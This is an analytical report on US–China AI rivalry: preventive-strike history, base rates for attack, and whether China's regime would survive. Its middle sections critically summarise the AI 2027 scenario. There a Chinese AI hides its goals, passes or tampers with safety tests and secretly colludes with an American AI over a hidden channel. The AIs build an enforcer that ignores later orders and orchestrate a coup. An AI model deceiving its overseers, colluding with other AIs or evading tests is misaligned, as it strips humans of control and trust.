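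Kennedy first hoped to act with Moscow, which had fallen out with Beijing. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options that ranged from propaganda to a blockade, sabotage, air attacks and a tactical nuclear weapon. They advised against using force without Soviet support, because China might retaliate and the war might spread. In July, Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said that a China with nuclear weapons would become more restrained.

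Washington then looked at acting without the Soviets. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed a commando raid in September. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as the plant at Baotou without being shot down. He didn't want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that he had approved in 1961. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

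The strongest case against attacking China's nuclear program came from Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department. He argued in 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because China could not strike back at America if the United States attacked it. In April 1964 he added that bombing would delay China by perhaps four or five years, after which Beijing would probably rebuild underground. He also warned that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and that the United States might not know where all the important sites were.

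American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and suspected that Baotou had a plutonium reactor. Baotou was actually a fuel plant, and China was building its reactor at Jiuquan. The bomb it tested on 16 October 1964 used enriched uranium. The planners of a raid on Baotou would have misunderstood what they were hitting, though the raid might still have disrupted the uranium supply.

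Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, let the test go ahead. He was running for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation. *All Options on the Table* (Whitlark 2021) puts more weight on leaders' own beliefs than on the balance of power. A review of her work published by the Carnegie Endowment describes Kennedy as a pessimist about the spread of nuclear weapons and Johnson as an optimist, which would explain why they treated the same options differently. If she is right, a forecast based only on how far China has fallen behind omits the beliefs of the person most likely to decide its response.

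### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

The 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union is the crisis most like the one the scenarios describe, and China was the weaker nuclear power. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Most historians think Beijing planned the attack, probably to discourage Soviet pressure on the border. More fighting followed, and in August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch in Washington how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear facilities.

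Historians disagree about whether Moscow meant its threat to attack China's nuclear program or was trying to frighten Beijing into talks. Fuhrmann counts it as a strike that the Soviet Union seriously considered. China had tested its first bomb less than five years earlier and had few ways of delivering one to a Soviet city. But Soviet leaders couldn't be sure of destroying every weapon, and they might have faced a long war against an enormous army. Washington also made clear that it didn't want an attack.

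The threat led to talks. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport in September, and border negotiations began in October. China's leaders still feared that the negotiations were cover for a surprise attack, so they left the capital and put the army on alert. Over the next three years they also improved relations with the United States. They did not give up their nuclear weapons or attack first.

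Even so, Zhenbao is a reason not to assume that a weaker China would avoid force. China had also sent troops against American-led forces in Korea in 1950, when the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and China had none. Both times, Chinese leaders fought a far stronger nuclear power close to their own borders, over territory and security, and kept the fighting away from the enemy's homeland. A clash around Taiwan would resemble these cases more than a strike on a data centre in Texas would.

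### How the Soviet Union reacted when it was behind

By 1962 the Soviet Union was far behind the United States in intercontinental missiles and feared that the gap would grow. Khrushchev took an enormous risk to narrow it quickly, though he did not attack. He secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, from which they could reach much of the United States. He also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion. Copeland argues that the state that foresaw its own decline set off each of the main crises of the early Cold War.

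The Strategic Defense Initiative is a closer parallel to AI, because the Soviet Union feared a technology that did not exist yet. President Reagan announced this research programme in March 1983 to develop a way of shooting down nuclear missiles in flight. Soviet leaders concluded that a working shield would let the United States strike first and then shoot down whatever missiles the Soviet Union had left. In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary has the same fear.

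Moscow had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, through an intelligence programme called RYaN that told officers abroad to watch for clues such as lights on late in government ministries. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, and weeks later a Soviet warning system falsely reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. In November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some nuclear-armed aircraft on alert. An American review in 1990 concluded that relations might have been on a "hair trigger", but some historians doubt that the Soviet leadership ever expected an attack.

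If there was a danger that autumn, it was that Moscow might fire by mistake. There is no evidence that Soviet leaders planned to attack the United States to stop its research on a missile shield. Their scientists advised that decoys and extra missiles could defeat a shield for much less than it would cost to build one. Mikhail Gorbachev tried and failed to negotiate limits on the programme at the Reykjavik summit in 1986, but he signed a separate missile treaty the next year.

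The Soviet Union could risk waiting because the shield was many years from working, if it could work at all. The Soviets also had thousands of warheads they could use to overwhelm an early version. China has a smaller arsenal, and if its government believed *AI 2027*, it would think it had only months to respond. But China could also use the countermeasures that Fearon describes.

### What the strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran achieved

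The states that did suffer peacetime strikes were much weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building near Baghdad. *Preventive War and Its Alternatives* (Reiter 2006) argues that the raid, the best-known example of a successful preventive strike, did little to delay an Iraqi bomb. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and international inspectors would have noticed an attempt.

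Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor may have sped up Iraq's nuclear programme. Saddam Hussein released a leading nuclear scientist from prison to work on a bomb, increased the programme's staff and funding more than 15-fold, and spread it across secret sites. In 1991 American and allied forces made nearly 1,000 air and missile attacks on Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons facilities. They hit most of their targets but missed much of the nuclear programme because they didn't know it was there. Israel did gain something from the raid, since France refused to rebuild the reactor and Iraq had to develop other methods on its own.

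Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 worked better. It destroyed an unfinished reactor at al-Kibar that North Korea had helped build, and Syria bulldozed the remains. No evidence has emerged that Syria replaced it. A single raid was enough because Syria depended on foreign help and had put its effort into one building.

Iran was a much harder target. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack less likely than the news suggested, because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. They also expected an attack to achieve little, since Iran had spread out its facilities, probably had some secret ones and could rebuild without foreign help. In 2024 Iran and Israel fired missiles at each other for the first time. Israel went to war with Iran in June 2025, and American planes bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The prediction was wrong, but events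 fit the reasoning behind it fairly well, because Iran and Israel had already fought openly before the 2025 attack.

American estimates of how long the 2025 bombing had delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years. The bombing wrecked much of Iran's enrichment equipment. But before the war Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and afterwards inspectors could not establish where it all was. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy had warned that a strike would be the start of a long campaign. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026, so they evidently didn't think the first war had settled the matter.

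Preventive strikes on nuclear programmes have generally worked best when the attacker moved early, before the target was close to building a bomb and while the programme still depended on one site. By the time a threat is obvious, the target has usually built more facilities and learned to hide them. A government trying to stop an AI project would have the same problem.

### Crash programmes

States that fall behind have more often tried to catch up. In August 1945 Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the NKVD, which ran the police and the prison camps, in charge of the Soviet bomb project. Beria had almost unlimited labour, including many prisoners, and could check his scientists' work against stolen American documents. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the project a year or two. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Beria's appointment, though much of the country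 was in ruins.

Mao Zedong authorised China's nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. Burr and Richelson write that he didn't expect to cancel out American nuclear strength but thought even a few weapons would raise China's standing. China relied less on spies than the Soviet Union had, and more on Soviet aid and scientists trained abroad. Moscow helped plan a plutonium complex and promised a sample bomb, but it began withdrawing from the agreement in June 1959, before delivering the sample or the key parts of the complex.

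China continued its bomb project without Soviet help, and code-named its first bomb 596 after June 1959, when the Soviets decided to end that help. It kept funding the project through a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and turned to uranium for the bomb. It tested the bomb a little over five years after the Soviet decision, and tested a hydrogen bomb less than three years later, in June 1967.

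This history suggests that cutting China off from foreign technology will not persuade its leaders to accept second place. China's response to the chip controls fits that pattern, since Beijing has funded its own chipmakers and Chinese companies have turned to smuggling and distillation. But the Soviet crash programme took four years and the Chinese one almost ten, and an intelligence explosion like the one in *AI 2027* would be over before a programme of either length had got far. Only the theft of a current model could shorten the delay enough to matter.

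### A rough base rate

The share of cases that ended in an attack depends on which cases are counted. Fuhrmann's survey, together with the later attacks on Iran, gives 11 pairs of countries in which one seriously considered striking the other's nuclear programme when the two were not at war with each other and the target had no nuclear weapons. Four of the 11 (36%) led to attacks: Israel on Iraq, Syria and Iran, and the United States on Iran. If Israel's cases are excluded, the only attack left is the one by the United States, which joined a war that Israel had started.

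Counting by programme gives a lower figure. Between 20 and 30 states have worked on nuclear weapons, depending on how serious the work must be to count. Jo and Gartzke leave out Egypt because it never got the large reactors it needed. Three of these states (Iraq, Syria and Iran), or 10–15%, suffered peacetime attacks of this kind.

Neither group of targets looks much like the United States. Fuhrmann also lists cases in which the target had nuclear weapons. The only attack among them came during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq, which American forces were already bombing, fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed. The table lists the seven episodes that seem closest to an AI race between great powers, including three in which the target had no bomb yet or only a few.

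| Years | State that feared losing ground | Its position | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–49 | Soviet Union | Behind the US | Crash programme and espionage |
| 1949–54 | United States | Ahead of the Soviet Union | Debated preventive war and rejected it |
| 1955–64 | China | Behind the US | Crash programme with Soviet aid |
| 1961–62 | Soviet Union | Behind the US | Put missiles in Cuba |
| 1961–64 | United States | Ahead of China | Planned strikes but did not attack |
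| 1969 | Soviet Union | Ahead of China | Threatened a strike, then negotiated |
| 1983–87 | Soviet Union | Behind the US | Went on alert, planned countermeasures, negotiated |

None of the seven episodes led to a preventive attack. A standard rule for estimating the probability of events that haven't happened yet adds one imaginary attack and one imaginary non-attack to the record, which gives one in nine, or 11% per episode. The true rate could be much higher, since even at 35% there would be about a one-in-20 chance of seeing no attack in seven episodes. The same rule gives 17% for the four episodes in which the fearful state was behind, but four cases are too few for the higher figure to mean much.

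A reasonable starting estimate is therefore about a 10% chance that China would openly attack American AI projects during a serious scare, and there are reasons to go lower. The United States held back in the early 1960s even though it was overwhelmingly stronger than its rivals, whereas China would be attacking a country that could destroy it. The estimate should be much higher for sabotage. It should also be much higher for some use of force near Taiwan, because China has fought close to its borders before, though it might use force there for reasons unrelated to AI.

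The cases are also a biased sample. Historians know about the planning of 1963 because American officials wrote it down and the government later released many of the papers. Chinese and Soviet leaders may have considered attacks that remain secret, which would make the share of plans that ended in attacks look too high. The seven episodes are also not independent, because they involve only three governments and leaders learned from earlier crises.

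AI progress is also harder to see than a nuclear programme. Kennedy's analysts could photograph China's nuclear plants from the air but still misjudged what China was making. Leaders would be even less sure how dangerous a rival's AI was and what to hit, so a deliberate attack is probably less likely than the nuclear record suggests.

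## How the scenarios reach political upheaval in China

China's rulers could also lose power without a war. Of the scenarios, only *AI 2027* describes how, in its "slowdown" ending. It covers the Party's fall in two short paragraphs, but most of the causes lie two years earlier, in how each government handles its own AI in the first half of 2028.

### From a list of strategies to a coup

In late 2027 OpenBrain gives up its lead to build models whose reasoning people can read. It has enough compute to do this because the American projects have merged. DeepCent suspects that its own model also has hidden goals, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. In January 2028 the Party orders DeepCent to use an alignment method that is quick and reduces performance only a little. Everyone present expects the method to work, although DeepCent has even less expertise in alignment than OpenBrain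 had in August 2027.

In February the President chooses to race until the United States can crush China or destroy it from within. The American model Safer-3 also offers him two alternatives: keep American AI locked away, which would let China overtake the United States, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. In Beijing, DeepCent's model is making similar arguments.

By June, Chinese leaders have deployed a newer model, DeepCent-2, in the armed forces and are taking its advice on government. At a summit, American diplomats say that DeepCent-2 is probably hiding its goals, and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to tests that Safer-4, the newest American model, designs and older Chinese models build and run. DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has run security at China's data centres,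 since it could have tampered with the tests, and the talks get no further.

In July DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without the Party's knowledge, perhaps through hints in its public writing that only another superintelligence would understand. It admits that it doesn't care about China and wants resources for its own purposes. The two AIs divide the resources of outer space according to their relative strength, so Safer-4 gets most of them. In exchange for a few per cent more of these resources, DeepCent-2 is also willing to let Safer-4 turn China into "a US puppet state".

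Because neither AI trusts the other, they agree to design a new AI, Consensus-1, that will enforce their bargain regardless of later orders, and chips that can run only that AI. To get both governments to install Consensus-1, they draft a peace treaty that gives each country nearly everything it wants. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty, while Safer-4 tells the White House everything. Both governments sign, to public celebration in both countries, and begin replacing their chips in August. Once most chips run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to break the bargain would first have to defeat its own machines in a civil war.

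Around 2030, "surprisingly widespread" pro-democracy protests break out in China. The Party tries to suppress them, but its AI systems sabotage the attempt, and it concludes that DeepCent-2 has betrayed it. The protests grow into a bloodless, drone-assisted coup, followed by elections. The American and Chinese AIs have been planning this for years. Similar events follow in other countries, and countries join a world government that uses the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control.

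The scenario never shows the President ordering the coup. But he has known about the bargain since July 2028, his strategy allowed for destroying China from within, and an appendix credits the American AI with orchestrating the coup. The Chinese elections may also decide less than they appear to, because of who controls the world government.

### What the Party's fall depends on

Each step in this sequence depends on conditions that the scenario mostly takes for granted.

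| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| DeepCent-2 hides its goals | A rushed alignment method, and tests that fail to expose it |
| Beijing gives it power | Leaders who trust an AI with weapons and data-centre security within months |
| The two AIs make a bargain | A channel that people can't read, and an American AI that obeys its overseers |
| The treaty locks it in | Two governments willing to replace most of their chips with a joint design |
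| Protests spread | A grievance and a way to organise, neither of which the scenario describes |
| Repression fails | Police who can't work without AI |
| The coup succeeds | An army that stands aside or changes sides, and people ready to take over |

The Party falls because its own AI, DeepCent-2, betrays it. Popular anger at losing the AI race plays no part. The treaty hides the American victory from the Chinese public, and by 2029 poverty is disappearing even in developing countries. If DeepCent-2 had obeyed the Party, it would not have made the bargain, and the Party would have faced the same protests with a superintelligence on its side. Even without protests, the two AIs would have controlled the chips and many of the weapons. They could probably have removed the Party some other way or started the protests themselves, since Safer-3 could already outdo the CIA at mass influence.

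The largest gap in the scenario is that it doesn't mention China's soldiers. In May 2028 the robot forces are more advanced than human armies but much smaller. China has about two million soldiers, and nearly all of them would have to stay in barracks or join the coup for it to be bloodless. An AI that ran military communications might arrange this by blocking some orders and forging others. The scenario also doesn't explain who takes over in a country without an organised opposition.

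DeepCent-2's success in the tests is easier to believe. Rendall and colleagues note that today's leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. It is less clear that Chinese leaders would put such a system in charge of weapons so quickly. In the scenario, they do so because the Americans are doing the same.

The treaty also makes this ending awkward for anyone who wants Beijing to sign a real one. A Chinese official who read it would see the Americans gain control of China's machines through a verified agreement that was popular in both countries. Plan A doesn't carry the same danger, because it relies on human inspectors and public research instead of an AI designed by two other AIs. But it would still let foreigners into the data centres that the Party would depend on.

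### Why the "race" ending has no upheaval

DeepCent-2 betrays China in the "race" ending too. In early 2028, only DeepCent-2 understands what OpenBrain's Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. After the two AIs make their pact against the humans, the Party and the American government stay in office but have no real power. Both governments already do what the AIs want, so the AIs have no reason to overthrow them.

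A disloyal Chinese AI can therefore bring down the Party only if it has a partner that answers to people who want the Party gone. The two endings cover only two of the four possible combinations of these conditions.

| | Chinese AI obeys the Party | Chinese AI has its own goals |
|---|---|---|
| **American AI obeys its overseers** | Not in the scenario. Each government can use AI to protect itself | "Slowdown" ending: the Party falls |
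| **American AI has its own goals** | Not in the scenario. The American AI could sell out Washington | "Race" ending: the AIs capture both governments |

The two missing combinations matter because both favour the Party. The scenario rules them out by assuming that China, being behind, has no time to make its AI safe. Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers take less care. Anthropic reports that by 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. It also cites American government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

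These tests measure whether a model refuses to help criminals, not whether it has secret goals of its own. An easily manipulated model would be a risky tool for the police, since dissidents and foreign spies could manipulate it. But the Party could remove much of that risk by restricting access. The tests give little reason to think that a Chinese superintelligence would betray its government while an American one stayed loyal.

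The loyal American AI is the ending's most wishful assumption, as Kokotajlo and colleagues largely admit. They first wrote the "race" ending, which seemed most plausible to them, then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. The result, they write, relies on luck, intense technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They call its assumptions about alignment optimistic and state in two appendices that the ending is not a recommendation. By July 2026 Kokotajlo was arguing, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), that none of the default paths to superintelligence is safe. The forecast of a coup therefore depends on a loyal AI that its writers don't expect by default.

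Rendall and colleagues give another reason for doubt. An AI that starts out aligned may not stay that way, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems, as Safer-4 does. The White House couldn't easily tell if this had happened, because it can't read the hints that the two AIs exchange and must rely on Safer-4's account of what they agreed. In the "race" ending, too, an AI that American leaders trust tells them that a treaty and a joint successor will bring peace, so a president who received that advice would have trouble telling which ending he was in.

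### Overthrow, unemployment and lost prestige

Rendall and colleagues find in Aschenbrenner's argument the possibility that the United States might try to overthrow the Party without help from a Chinese AI. His chapter in *Situational Awareness* describes suitable weapons, including drone swarms that could threaten every enemy leader and official with instant death. He also named "whether the CCP survives" as one of the things at stake in an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026).

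But the settlement Aschenbrenner proposes would leave the Party in power. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits of superintelligence and promise "noninterference in their affairs". In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He proposes this partly to head off a last-ditch Chinese attack. The Party would risk overthrow only if it refused. It might well refuse, for fear that the United States would later break its promise.

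Mass unemployment could threaten the Party even if China kept up with the United States. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the AI+ policy could succeed so well that it disrupts society faster than the state can manage. Students who enter university at 18 might find that AI has transformed their field by the time they graduate at 22. He sees the most acute short-term danger among people who did well in the national entrance exam and took prestigious science and engineering degrees, because they did what was expected of them and might still find no jobs.

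About 12 million people graduate from Chinese universities each year. If AI removed a fifth of the jobs they would otherwise take, about 2.4 million more graduates would become unemployed each year. Youth unemployment is already high. In 2023, after the official rate for people aged 16 to 24 passed 21%, the government stopped publishing it for several months.

The Chinese government knows about the problem: its AI+ plan calls for assessments of the risks to employment, and Singer writes that technical experts working for a state standards body have studied falling demand for labour. He doesn't predict that the Party will fall, and he allows that AI might create new white-collar jobs. Anthropic lists political stability during the economic transition as one of four fronts of US–China competition, but sets the subject aside. A country that adopts AI quickly may face a greater risk of instability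 than one that falls behind, and the United States faces this risk too.

A loss of prestige would threaten the leader more directly than the political system. The Party presents itself as the force that ended China's weakness and made it a great power. If China visibly lost the AI race, or had to accept humiliating terms, senior officials might blame Xi and try to replace him. None of the scenarios develops this route, although *AI 2027* depicts hawks and people worried about safety competing for the General Secretary's attention.

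The elite would split over AI only if senior officials saw the defeat as serious, agreed that the leader caused it and organised against him without being caught. A lag of a few months probably wouldn't seem serious enough, especially while Chinese models rank near the top of international comparisons. Censors could hide a larger defeat from the public but not from the officials most able to act on it. Those officials are watched more closely than almost anyone else in China, which would make it harder for them to organise.

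### How AI could keep the Party in power

AI might instead make the Party much harder to remove, as Anthropic fears, by replacing its human enforcers, who can bring down a ruler if enough of them refuse orders, warn friends or change sides. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to control the population on a scale that people alone couldn't have managed.

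Aschenbrenner goes further and imagines millions of robotic police, near-perfect lie detectors and AIs that assess every citizen for signs of dissent. He writes that if the police and army obeyed one leader perfectly, there would be "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions".

*AI 2027* contains the same argument in an appendix about power grabs. Once AI-controlled drones and robots are stronger than the human army, whoever controls the AIs holds power, regardless of what human soldiers are willing to do. A new dictator could even replace the loyalists who helped him take power. Kokotajlo and colleagues apply this mainly to the United States, where executives or the President might seize control. In China the ruling party already controls the army and the police, so it would need only AI that obeyed it.

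China's police only need AI that is good enough to find dissidents, even if American AI is better. In 2028, a Chinese model two years behind an American one could still be far better at this than anything the police use now. A wide American lead might therefore limit China's power abroad but do little to weaken the Party at home.

### Evidence from surveillance and protest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI strengthens the Chinese government. They collected records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, and nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. They matched the contracts with a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI, and found that these companies had won 28,023 contracts with the police and other security agencies.

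Local security agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest, mostly in the following quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. Agencies that had bought more AI went on to hire fewer police and shift their recruitment towards skilled desk jobs, which fits Anthropic's claim that AI can replace human enforcers.

Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder, because the places that buy the most surveillance tend to be the ones that expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which local officials can't control. They used 18 measures, including rain, wind and temperature, to identify conditions that made unrest more likely, then compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, under those conditions. The same weather produced less unrest in prefectures that had already built up more security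 AI. AI in other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect local wealth or modernisation.

Repression also helped build the industry that supplies the Party with tools of control. Two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, including commercial products. It was also three times as likely to start exporting.

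This is good evidence that surveillance AI reduces unrest, but the unrest was mostly minor. On average, only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. Beraja and colleagues also caution that China does not yet owe its stability mainly to AI. Their data end before the largest recent test, in November 2022. People in many Chinese cities protested at once against Covid lockdowns, and some in Shanghai called for Xi to step down. China's cameras didn't prevent the protests, but police used phone data and facial recognition to trace participants. Within weeks, the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions.

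The 2022 protests show the limits of using AI only to identify people. Surveillance can help the state find organisers before a protest and punish participants afterwards, but the state still needs people who will use force against a large crowd once it has gathered. Replacing those people, as Aschenbrenner imagines, would take robots that no government yet has in large numbers. The evidence from China therefore only partly supports the claim that AI will make the Party impossible to remove.

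### When the Party would survive

If China's AI obeys the Party and jobs disappear slowly, the Party will probably become more secure. It would have time to retrain workers and pay benefits out of the growth that AI brings, while surveillance kept improving. Unemployment would be most dangerous for the Party if AI replaced millions of graduates before robots could replace the soldiers and police who might have to suppress their protests. Some of these soldiers and police would have unemployed children of their own.

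The length of that period depends on the speed of AI progress. It is short in *AI 2027*, where by October 2027 AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, and the United States expects to be making a million robots a month by mid-2028. If China followed the same path, the Party would face less than a year of serious danger, though most of the early robots would work in factories. If robotics progressed more slowly, the danger could last a decade. China's local governments, which would have to pay for much of the response, are also already short of money.

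An obedient AI could still bring down an individual leader, because the engineers and security officials who train it could secretly train it to obey them instead. *AI 2027* raises this danger for American companies, but it applies at least as well to a regime in which no court or legislature could expose the plot. A ruler who replaced a million police officers with AI would no longer need their loyalty, but he would depend on the few hundred people who understood the system. A plot among so few would be easier to organise and harder to detect.

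If the AI doesn't obey, the outcome depends on what the Party has let it control. An AI that only reads messages and watches cameras could hide a conspiracy or send the police to the wrong place, but the Party could then switch it off and go back to relying on informers and soldiers. An AI that also commanded drones and military communications could prevent the Party from doing either. The human control of AI that Xi has called for would protect him from such an AI, but human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so the Party can reduce either risk only by accepting more of the other.

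## What the record shows about how such regimes fall or survive

In *AI 2027*, the Party falls when mass protests grow into a coup, and elections follow. All of this has happened to other dictatorships, and political scientists have counted how often. None of those regimes had advanced AI, so the counts give an idea of how secure a regime like China's would be without it, but not of how likely AI would be to betray the regime.

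### Who removes dictators

Most dictators who lose power against their will are removed by members of their own regime. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, listed 316 authoritarian leaders who fell between 1946 and 2008, leaving out those who died naturally or left through a constitutional process, such as an election or a vote by a ruling body. Of the 303 whose fall he could explain, regime insiders removed 205 (68%), popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

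Svolik counts any forced removal of a leader by insiders as a coup, even if no soldiers took part. His examples include Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, which covers more than 2,000 regimes from 1789 to 2016, also finds that coups are one of the two most common ways for a regime to end. The other is a change of system guided by the rulers themselves.

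Protest and defection often combine to bring down a regime. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally of about 100,000 people in Bucharest, and the crowd turned on him. He ordered the security forces to disperse it, but as protests spread across the country, the army stopped using force. Soldiers captured him within three days and executed him after a summary trial. Svolik classifies this as a popular uprising, although the army's refusal to use force decided the outcome. There are therefore precedents for the protests that lead to a coup in *AI 2027*, but the scenario gives no reason for the soldiers to change sides.

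Removing a dictator doesn't always remove the regime. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) defines a regime by the rules that determine which group supplies the leaders and influences policy, so Khrushchev's fall changed the Soviet leader but not the regime. Its data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. About 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

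A coup against Xi would be more likely to produce another General Secretary than to lead to an election. Democratisation has become more common since the Cold War, but Geddes and colleagues find it less likely when force ends a dictatorship or when the dictator had wide personal control over policy. The coup in *AI 2027* is bloodless, which makes democratisation more likely than a violent coup would.

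### How often mass protest succeeds

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, the Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth counts 303 armed and 325 mostly nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence, with a record number of nonviolent ones between 2010 and 2019. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns from 1940 to 2010 succeeded, according to a summary of Chenoweth's work by Waging Nonviolence (2017). Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* reports that since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and 8% of violent ones have succeeded.

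Chenoweth's Nonviolent Action Lab reports a much lower success rate. It finds that governments have defeated about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010, though this figure probably covers a narrower group of movements and more recent years. On this record, if a large nonviolent campaign for democracy formed in China, its chance of success would be between one in ten and one in three.

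Recent nonviolent campaigns have drawn fewer participants, which seems to explain their lower success rate better than greater brutality does. It is harder for a government to punish everyone in a large crowd, and soldiers are more likely to find people they know there. Between 1955 and 2013, 23% of nonviolent campaigns suffered mass killings, compared with 68% of violent ones, and Chenoweth found that such killings had become rarer.

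These success rates apply only to movements that became large enough to count as campaigns. Most discontent never grows that large, especially where the state bans independent unions, parties and churches that could organise it. Even China's Covid protests of 2022 lasted only days. The chance that mass protest brings down the Party is the chance that a campaign forms multiplied by the chance that it then succeeds, and in China a campaign is very unlikely to form.

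### Why regimes born in revolution last

China's regime belongs to an unusually durable group. Autocracies born in social revolution last nearly 40 years on average and others only 15, according to research by Jean Lachapelle, Steven Levitsky, Lucan Way and Adam Casey, summarised in Inkstick. In a social revolution, a mass movement from outside the state overthrows the old regime by force and then transforms society. The researchers found that just 20 of 355 autocracies since 1900 began this way, including those of the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Iran.

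Levitsky and Way trace this durability to war. Revolutionaries who seize property or attack religion make powerful enemies at home and abroad, and usually have to fight them. Some lose, as the Hungarian Communists did within months in 1919. The survivors emerge with leaders who regard defection as treason, an army that the ruling party built, and few rival organisations. Each of these removes a common cause of breakdown. In China most of the fighting came before 1949, so the Party already had its own army when it took power.

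Revolutionary regimes have been less than half as likely to fall in a given year as other party regimes, so having a ruling party can't fully explain why they last longer. But there are few cases, and the effect may fade. The generation that fought China's civil war is gone, and its successors joined a party that already controlled the best jobs in the country.

### A five-year base rate

If a regime has the same probability *h* of falling each year, it survives five years with probability (1 − *h*)^5. Its chance of falling within five years is therefore 1 − (1 − *h*)^5.

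Levitsky, Way and their colleagues estimate that 71% of revolutionary regimes survived for at least 30 years, compared with 19% of other autocracies. If a regime's chance of falling, *h*, is the same every year, solving (1 − *h*)^30 = 0.71 gives about 1.1% a year for revolutionary regimes. The same calculation gives 5.4% for other autocracies.

China's regime is 77 years old, so its risk might differ from the average. Six of the 20 revolutionary regimes had passed the age of 50 by 2015, and two of those six had fallen, the Soviet Union's at 74 and Mexico's at 85. The six had spent a combined 95 years past the age of 50, so they fell at a rate of 2.1% a year.

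| Comparison group | Yearly rate of breakdown | Chance of falling within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary regimes | 1.1% | 6% |
| Revolutionary regimes over 50 years old | 2.1% | 10% |
| Monarchies | 2% | 10% |
| Non-revolutionary autocracies | 5.4% | 24% |
| Military regimes | 13% | 50% |

The rates for monarchies and military regimes come from Geddes and colleagues, whose data also allow a rough check on the average. The data cover 280 autocratic regimes over 4,587 country-years. If all 280 had ended, the average rate of collapse would have been 6.1% a year. Some were still in power in 2010, so the true average is lower, which is consistent with the 5.4% for non-revolutionary regimes.

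A reasonable starting estimate for China is therefore a 6–10% chance of collapse over five years. The rate for old revolutionary regimes rests on only two collapses, so one more or one fewer would change it by half. The formula also assumes the same risk every year, but regimes tend to fall during crises, and a visible defeat by the United States might be such a crisis.

### Whether defeat by a rival topples regimes

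The best-known examples of regimes that fell after losing to a rival involve wars. Japan defeated China's Qing dynasty in 1895 and took Taiwan and a huge indemnity. The dynasty lasted another 16 years. After foreign troops occupied Beijing in 1900, it tried to catch up by creating modern schools and a Western-style army. In 1905 it abolished the civil service examinations, which had given educated men a reason to support it. In October 1911 soldiers of the new army mutinied at Wuchang, province after province broke away, and the emperor abdicated in February 1912. Defeat contributed to the fall mainly by forcing reforms that the dynasty couldn't control.

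Russia under Nicholas II shows how much the army's loyalty matters. In 1905, while Russia was losing a war with Japan, strikes, peasant revolts and naval mutinies spread across the empire. The tsar made peace in September and promised an elected parliament in October. Most of the army stayed loyal and put down the revolution. In March 1917, during the war with Germany, the Petrograd garrison joined the crowds instead of shooting at them. The senior generals then advised Nicholas to abdicate, and he did within days.

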